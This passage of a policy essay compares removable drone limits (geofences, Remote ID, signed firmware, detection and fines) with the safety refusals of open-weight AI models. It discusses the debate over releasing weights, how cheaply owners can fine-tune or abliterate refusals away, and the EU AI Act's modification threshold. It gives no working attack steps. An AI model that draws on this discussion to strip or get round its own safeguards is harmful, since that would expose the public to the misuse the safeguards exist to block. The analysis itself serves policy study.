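The formula leaves out authorised owners because their attempts aren't risky. Suppose there are also 300 authorised attempts, each worth 1 unit of benefit, and the limit blocks half of them. The limit then prevents 927.5 units of harm and loses 150 units of benefit, which is a net gain. But if one of the blocked flights was a search for a missing child, worth 1,000 units, the lost benefit is greater than the harm prevented.

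Determined owners can escape this burden by removing the limit. People who respect the rules keep it, along with its mistakes.

Enough annoyance can also turn the public against a limit that works. Drivers with the 1974 seat-belt interlock could not idle the engine without buckling up, and Congress soon prohibited NHTSA from requiring the device. A light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds replaced it. In a 1976 study at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers in rental cars with the eight-second version wore belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. Nearly 30 years later, according to the Transportation Research Board, NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of anything the public might find too intrusive.

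DJI's warnings may do better than a chime that stops by itself, since pilots have to dismiss them before they fly.

### Counting a removable limit as security

In 1972 NHTSA let carmakers install either a buzzer and a light or passive restraints, such as air bags, which protect people who take no action themselves. Almost all chose the buzzer, which drivers could easily bypass. When passive restraints fell further behind schedule, the agency required the interlock as a stopgap. Automatic protection was not due to become compulsory in all new cars until the 1990 models.

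The buzzer didn't cause that whole delay, but the rule let carmakers meet a safety requirement with something that barely worked in privately owned cars. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by accepting a model's refusals as a reason to allow its release.

Weak tests of tamper resistance make this mistake easier to make. The framework by Tse and colleagues sensibly guards against it by allowing unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that other people may make from it, including uncensored ones. A maker can count on refusals to stop careless users, but should assume that pᵢ is close to zero for determined ones.

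### The dispute over releasing open weights

People who favour releasing weights usually ask how much risk a new model adds beyond that from tools already available. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or last year's model, withholding the new one achieves little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and concluded that existing research was too weak to measure the added risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was broad agreement by January 2025 that this was the right comparison. OpenAI gave this comparison extra weight when assessing gpt-oss.

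This side also points to the benefits of access. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power. Tse and colleagues add that organisations can run open models on confidential data that has to stay on site, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and use them to find flaws in their own systems. Some research into how models work is impossible without the weights.

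The other side worries about rare attempts that could do enormous harm. Nobody can recall released weights or make every user install a fix. Open-weight models are also close behind the leading closed ones, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that the gap had shortened. So a dangerous ability that appears in a guarded, hosted model could be available in an unguarded one within months. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open-weight model may need to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

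OpenAI has warned that small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

#### What each side has to show

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. The assessor specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

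A maker that wants to release a model has to pass this test with the model's refusals removed and good tools attached. It should compare the model with both a fixed starting point and the latest rival. It also has to show that the benefits it claims depend on releasing the weights. For example, a clinic without reliable internet could not use a hosted service, but a small company that only wants a cheap model could.

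Opponents of a release have to describe a believable route from the model to severe harm and show that the model removes an obstacle people actually face. Better laboratory advice adds little if the main obstacle is getting the materials. Opponents also have to show that withholding the model would keep people from getting the same ability elsewhere for a useful length of time, which is difficult if another company plans to release something similar next month.

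People who argue that a release is dangerous can't reasonably be expected to point to a disaster as proof. If a release creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, there is still a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten quiet years would be only slightly more likely without that risk, so their case has to depend mainly on tests of what altered models can do and on evidence about who would use them. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

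## Which protections stay outside the owner's control?

A protection stays outside the owner's control if someone else runs the equipment it depends on. Many proposed replacements for onboard limits only partly meet this condition, because some component of them is inside the drone or the downloaded model file.

| Protection | Who controls it | What a determined owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
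| Remote ID | The owner, since the drone broadcasts it | Turn it off, or fly a drone without it |
| Radar, radio and camera detection | Airports, police and security agencies | Fly where there are no sensors |
| Fines and seizures | Regulators, police and courts | Avoid identification |
| Signed firmware | The maker has the key, the owner has the device | Find a flaw in the check |
| Remote attestation | The service that demands the proof | Do without the service |
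| Keeping a model on a server | The maker | Mislead the model, or use another one |
| Testing and delaying a release | The maker, until release | Wait, or use a rival's model |
| Checks on materials and services | Suppliers, banks and other companies | Find a supplier that doesn't check |

### Remote ID is another onboard limit

DJI has cited Remote ID as a reason it no longer needs to block flights. But the drone itself broadcasts the signal, so Remote ID has the same weakness as the geofence. To try to address this, the FAA requires makers to make tampering difficult. It also requires drones with built-in Remote ID to test the equipment before take-off and stay grounded if it isn't working, but this check is another onboard limit.

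Owners have already tampered with this kind of broadcast, using the "1001" firmware and, if its sellers' claims are true, the altered app from October 2026.

Other owners don't need to tamper with their drones. GAO's *Drones* (2024) explains that people don't have to register a drone of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less if they fly it strictly under the recreational rules, and the Remote ID requirement generally applies only to drones that need registration. The DJI Mini 3 Pro, the model that hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles, weighs 249 grams with its standard battery. A pilot who flies one into closed airspace breaks the recreational rules and so loses the exemption, but losing it doesn't make the drone start broadcasting Remote ID.

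Many owners of heavier drones were slow to comply with the Remote ID rule. The FAA delayed enforcement by six months, to March 2024, partly because there weren't enough add-on transmitters for older drones. A year later, most registrations still didn't include Remote ID.

The signal's limited range is a further problem. The FAA originally proposed that drones also report their position over the internet, but dropped the idea after public objections and technical difficulties. It kept only the short-range Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal and set no minimum range. A receiver manufacturer told ASSURE that its receivers pick up the signal from about 3 nautical miles away in cities and 7 in the countryside. In ASSURE's own data, two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of the receiver, although this partly reflects where people were flying.

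A receiver with a range of 3 nautical miles covers about 97 square kilometres. A city the size of Los Angeles would need at least 13 receivers, even with no gaps or overlap between their coverage areas. If no receiver is within range, nobody records a drone's broadcast.

Remote ID also depends on someone using the information it broadcasts, and GAO found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about it. The FAA was building a system to give police quick access to owners' details, but had no timeline for releasing it.

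Remote ID provides a lot of information about people who leave it on. ASSURE's follow-on project, A83, used 166 receivers at 64 locations. According to DroneXL (2026), 58% of the flights A83 detected in areas covered by the FAA's height maps were above the mapped limit. In *Small UAS Detection*, Johnson studied 335 flights by 150 drones near Fort Lauderdale's airport over 92 days and also found many above the limit. Some of these pilots may have had permission. The rest were breaking a rule while broadcasting their position, so they either didn't know the rule or didn't expect anyone to act on it.

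DJI's geofencing only warned pilots in most of this airspace, so it prevented fewer such flights than DroneXL suggests. At Daytona Beach in 2019, when the geofencing still blocked flights in some areas, about a third of flights were above the mapped altitude limit.

### Detection without the drone's help

Radar detects drones by bouncing radio waves off them, so it can find one that broadcasts nothing. Cameras and microphones don't depend on a broadcast either. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* lists all three among the sensors in use, along with receivers that pick up drones' radio signals.

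Radio receivers are a partial exception, since they work only if the drone or its controller transmits. Most pilots steer by radio, and a receiver can often pick up that link even if the owner has disabled Remote ID and every other identification feature. But a drone on a preprogrammed route may need no link, and both armies in Ukraine control some drones through optical fibre instead of radio.

Radar can in principle detect those drones, but ASSURE notes that it has trouble with small objects that fly low and slowly. It also shows where the drone is, but not who is flying it. The FAA's *UAS Detection Technical Considerations* warns that the pilot may not be near the drone, so an airport may have to watch a wider area than its runways. The agency adds that the number of sensors needed varies by airport, and that drone technology changes fast enough to make detection equipment obsolete.

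The main difficulty is coverage. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, an article from a Washington research institute, reports that stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Until December 2025, no state or local police officer could legally bring a drone down. The SAFER SKIES Act then allowed officers with the right training to do so, but only about 60 had completed it in time for the 2026 World Cup.

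#### The World Cup

The tournament was the largest American test of these measures so far. The FAA used nearly 250 temporary restrictions to close the airspace around stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites. Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026) cites an FBI figure of almost 1,600 detections, so agencies seized a little under half as many drones as they detected.

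That rate is impressive, but it took an unusual amount of money and staff. The federal government gave the host cities and states $250 million for equipment, or about $357,000 for each drone seized. The real cost per drone is lower, because the equipment will outlast the tournament and the publicity presumably deterred some pilots. The U.S. Coast Guard alone sent more than 70 counter-drone operators.

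An onboard block is best at stopping people who are careless rather than malicious. CSIS describes the most likely threat as "carelessness at volume", meaning hobbyists who want photographs. By early July the FBI had seized more than 500 drones, and very few of the pilots had malicious intent.

A removable block can therefore make outside detection more useful, even though it does nothing against an attacker. Suppose 500 careless pilots and 2 attackers each fly a drone toward a stadium. Without blocks, 1 drone in 251 is hostile. If blocks stop 90% of the careless pilots, 1 in 26 is hostile. Officials running the tournament's defences told CSIS that they had roughly 90 seconds to decide what to do about a drone, so having fewer harmless drones to assess would help.

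### Fines and the chance of getting caught

Detection also makes punishment possible. In March 2026 a man launched a drone from a public viewing area between two active runways at Charlotte's airport to film a social media post for a client. WSOC-TV's *Drone confiscated after unauthorized flight near Charlotte airport* reports that the airport's detection system flagged the flight immediately. The drone flew for seven minutes at heights of 32 to 100 feet. The man had not registered the drone properly, but federal air marshals tracked it and the authorities later seized it.

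*Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the pilot admitted unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft in September. He faced up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and no sentencing date had been set.

The system worked well here, but it didn't prevent the flight. If his drone had been a DJI model with the old no-fly zones, it would probably have stayed on the ground.

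The FAA has also become stricter. It used to require only corrective measures from careless pilots who were willing to follow the rules in future. Since 21 January 2026, its staff have had to take legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. The agency can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation (FAA, 2026).

The FAA's actual fines have been smaller and rare. Its summary of enforcement in 2025 lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 flights, and action against eight pilots' licences. By comparison, researchers at Daytona Beach found 252 flights without a matching approval near a single airport in 30 days in 2019. Even if many of those pilots had some other permission, the chance of a fine was very small.

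For a pilot who weighs the risk, the expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $20,000 fine, that is $20 if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and $2,000 if it is 1 in 10. Raising the maximum fine makes little difference to a pilot who expects to get away with it.

The speed of enforcement also matters. One of the 2025 fines was for a flight near the Super Bowl in February 2023. In April 2026 the FAA started a faster procedure called DETER, described in a Federal Register notice (2026). First-time offenders can get a reduced penalty if they accept it within 10 days and give up the right to appeal. The FAA will at first offer this only at selected places and times, and it excludes serious cases such as armed drones.

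The notice says the programme will deter "clueless, careless, and criminal violations". But a fine can't deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule, unless they have already heard about other people's fines. An onboard warning at least reaches them before take-off. Determined pilots know the rule and can try to avoid identification, for example by using an unregistered drone or leaving before the police arrive.

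### Why model users are harder to punish

Punishing drone pilots is practical because the drone has to be at the scene and the pilot is usually nearby. In the A83 data, more than 92% of flights stayed within half a nautical mile of the pilot, so police who can see the drone often have a fairly small area to search for the pilot.

Someone who runs an altered model at home could be in any country. Months may pass between the model's answer and the crime. If the crime is fraud, investigators can follow the money as they would in any other fraud case. But a fraudulent email doesn't normally show which model wrote it, so prosecuting the fraud may not reveal who supplied the model.

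People who sell or publish ways around safety limits are easier to identify and act against than people who use them. Chinese police caught people who removed drone limits partly because they advertised online and took payments. Hugging Face can delete an altered model or close an account, but copies people have already downloaded remain.

Deterrence also has limits even when offenders can be identified. A fine can discourage a pilot from flying over a stadium again, but if an altered model contributes to a disaster, punishment comes too late to help the victims. Some attackers also don't expect to survive or don't care what happens to them.

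### Signed firmware and remote attestation

A drone's maker can keep a secret key from the owner. With signed firmware, the maker uses this key to compute a signature for each new version. The drone stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It checks the signature before installing or starting the firmware and rejects any version that someone has changed.

Firmware signing stops an owner from simply editing the firmware and loading it back. The maker keeps the signing key, but the signature check runs on the owner's drone. An owner who finds a flaw in the check can skip it, and an old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. DJI signs its firmware, but the "1001" group still altered Mavic 3 drones.

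Remote attestation moves the decision to somebody else's computer. It lets a device prove to a distant service which software it is running, in four steps:

1. The service sends the device a random number.
2. A protected chip in the device calculates a short fingerprint of the software that is running.
3. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that the owner can't easily extract.
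4. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved versions.

The random number is different every time, so the owner can't record a valid answer and replay it after altering the software. If the fingerprint is wrong, the service rejects the device.

Refusing service to altered devices works well if the owner needs the service. A bank can refuse to let its app make payments from an altered phone, and an online game can turn away a player with modified software. The owner can still alter the device but loses access to the service.

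A camera drone can fly without an online service. The FAA could refuse automated approvals to any drone that failed attestation, but that would not stop a pilot who never asks for approval. A law could require drones to get permission from a server before every take-off, but the drone itself would have to enforce that requirement, so an owner could try to remove it. The requirement would also ground rescue teams' drones in places without a connection.

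The owner of an open-weight model can run it on a private computer without proving to anyone that it is unmodified. A maker could instead distribute encrypted weights that run only inside protected chips, and release the decryption key after attestation confirms that the software is unmodified. The model would no longer be open-weight, because the customer couldn't use the weights outside those chips. This would be a reasonable compromise for a hospital that wants to keep its data on site. But the owner would have physical access to the chip, and researchers with such access have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips.

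### Control before release

The strongest protection for a model is to keep its weights on the maker's servers, where nobody can fine-tune away the refusals without the maker's cooperation. Users can still word requests misleadingly, open new accounts after a ban, or train another model on its answers.

Keeping an AI model's protections outside the owner's control depends on the maker keeping the weights secure. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A leaked copy is as hard to recall as one the maker released on purpose.

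Server access has drawbacks for users. Supporters of open weights point to problems with confidential data and research. The company may also change or withdraw the model halfway through a study, and a business or government that relies on it can lose access because of a price rise, a policy change or a dispute between countries. Drone owners had much the same complaints about DJI's permanent connection to their phones. With models, though, the connection gives the maker effective control, which makes the drawbacks easier to justify for the most dangerous models.

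A maker that wants to publish a model's weights has to test the model first, while it can still decide not to release it. OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss model is the clearest example. A month after release, the same test could only have shown how serious the risk was. Test results can also help a maker choose between releasing the full model, releasing a smaller one, and offering access through a server. The maker has to leave dangerous material out of the training data even earlier.

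The maker can also offer the model on a server for some months before publishing the weights. It can then watch how people try to misuse the model and may discover a danger that its own tests missed.

How much the delay helps depends on what others do with it. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, companies can use the hosted version to find and fix their own before attackers get the weights, so a few months could make a big difference. For a model that helps with biological weapons, useful defences may include new vaccines or better ventilation in public buildings, which take years.

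Competitors can also cut the delay short. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version because of worries about misuse. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of that version, which OpenAI didn't release until November. A leading model today costs much more to reproduce than GPT-2 did, but a rival company can have the same effect by releasing its own open-weight model.

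### Checks on materials and services

A person who wants to cause physical harm usually needs more than advice. To make a virus from its genetic sequence, for instance, someone has to obtain the DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used an altered model, a hosted one or a textbook.

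A great advantage of screening DNA orders is that a model's owner can't remove it by changing the model's weights. But a determined customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several suppliers or buy a laboratory machine that makes DNA. A capable model might suggest these steps. Screening works best if every supplier does it and suppliers can compare suspicious orders.

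Other kinds of misuse also depend on steps outside the owner's control. A bank can delay an unusual payment long enough for a fraud victim to reconsider, and a software company can fix the flaw that an attacker's program relies on. These measures have to be in place before the attack, and the banks, software companies and laboratories that pay for them had no say in the model's release.

Some harms have no such bottleneck. Someone who wants a model to write threats or harassment needs only the text and a way to send it.

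### Is it illegal to remove a limit?

The law can forbid an alteration even if the maker can't prevent it. For drones, the rules vary a lot between countries.

The EU sets technical requirements for drones that carry its class labels. Most labelled consumer models above 250 grams need remote identification and a "geo-awareness" system, which must warn the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to block the flight. DJI's switch to warnings in Europe was compatible with this. If an owner alters a labelled drone so that it fails the requirements, they can no longer rely on the label and may need special authorisation for flights that were previously allowed.

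China goes further, with a mandatory national standard that requires civilian drones to have an electronic fence as well as remote identification. Under regulations in force since January 2024, modifications to smaller drones must meet the mandatory standards, and an owner who changes a drone's height limit or its ability to stay within permitted airspace must report the change to a national platform. Prosecutors have also used computer-crime law against people who sell alterations, as in Hu's case. The low prices in 2026 suggest this hasn't ended the trade.

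American aviation law didn't require DJI's geofence, so removing it was not in itself an aviation offence, but disabling required Remote ID equipment and then flying generally is. Copyright law may also apply. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for that purpose. Firmware is a copyrighted work, and encryption that keeps the owner out of it could count as such a measure. A geofence controls access to airspace, not to a copyrighted work, so the owner's liability may depend on which technical measure he bypassed to reach it.

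The US government grants exceptions to Section 1201 every three years. One allows people to bypass software locks to repair consumer devices, but repair means restoring the device to its original specifications. Removing a working geofence would be hard to describe as repair.

Section 1201 has little relevance to open-weight models because their makers publish the weights without a lock. Their licences also often permit modification. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which expressly allows it.

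#### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

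Removing refusals falls far short of that. The table uses the earlier example of a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

| Modification | Share of original training compute | Distance below one third |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 0.00007% | 500,000 times |
| The same data, used five times | 0.0003% | 100,000 times |
| The *Deep Ignorance* attack | 0.055% | 600 times |

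To reach the threshold, an owner would have to fine-tune the example model on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $10 million. Abliteration involves no further training.

Compute may not be the only test. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the international law firm CMS, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm across the EU). A regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, however little compute it took. But the Commission's FAQ says most fine-tuning won't trigger the duties, which gives that argument little support.

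Even an owner who became a provider would have limited duties. The Commission says a modifier's duties cover only the modification itself, which mainly means documenting the changes and the new training data. An owner could therefore remove every refusal and still comply by documenting how they did it.

The guideline still appears to be current. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems and giving the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The one-third figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, so amending the Act didn't automatically change it. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026,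 exactly a year after the Commission published the original ones. That date is probably a mistake, but if the guidelines were revised, the threshold could be different. Either way, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act puts much more pressure on the original maker. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its maker then has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the maker from these duties. The Commission can fine a company that neglects them, but the person who later uploads a version without refusals may be hard to fine because they may be known only by a username.
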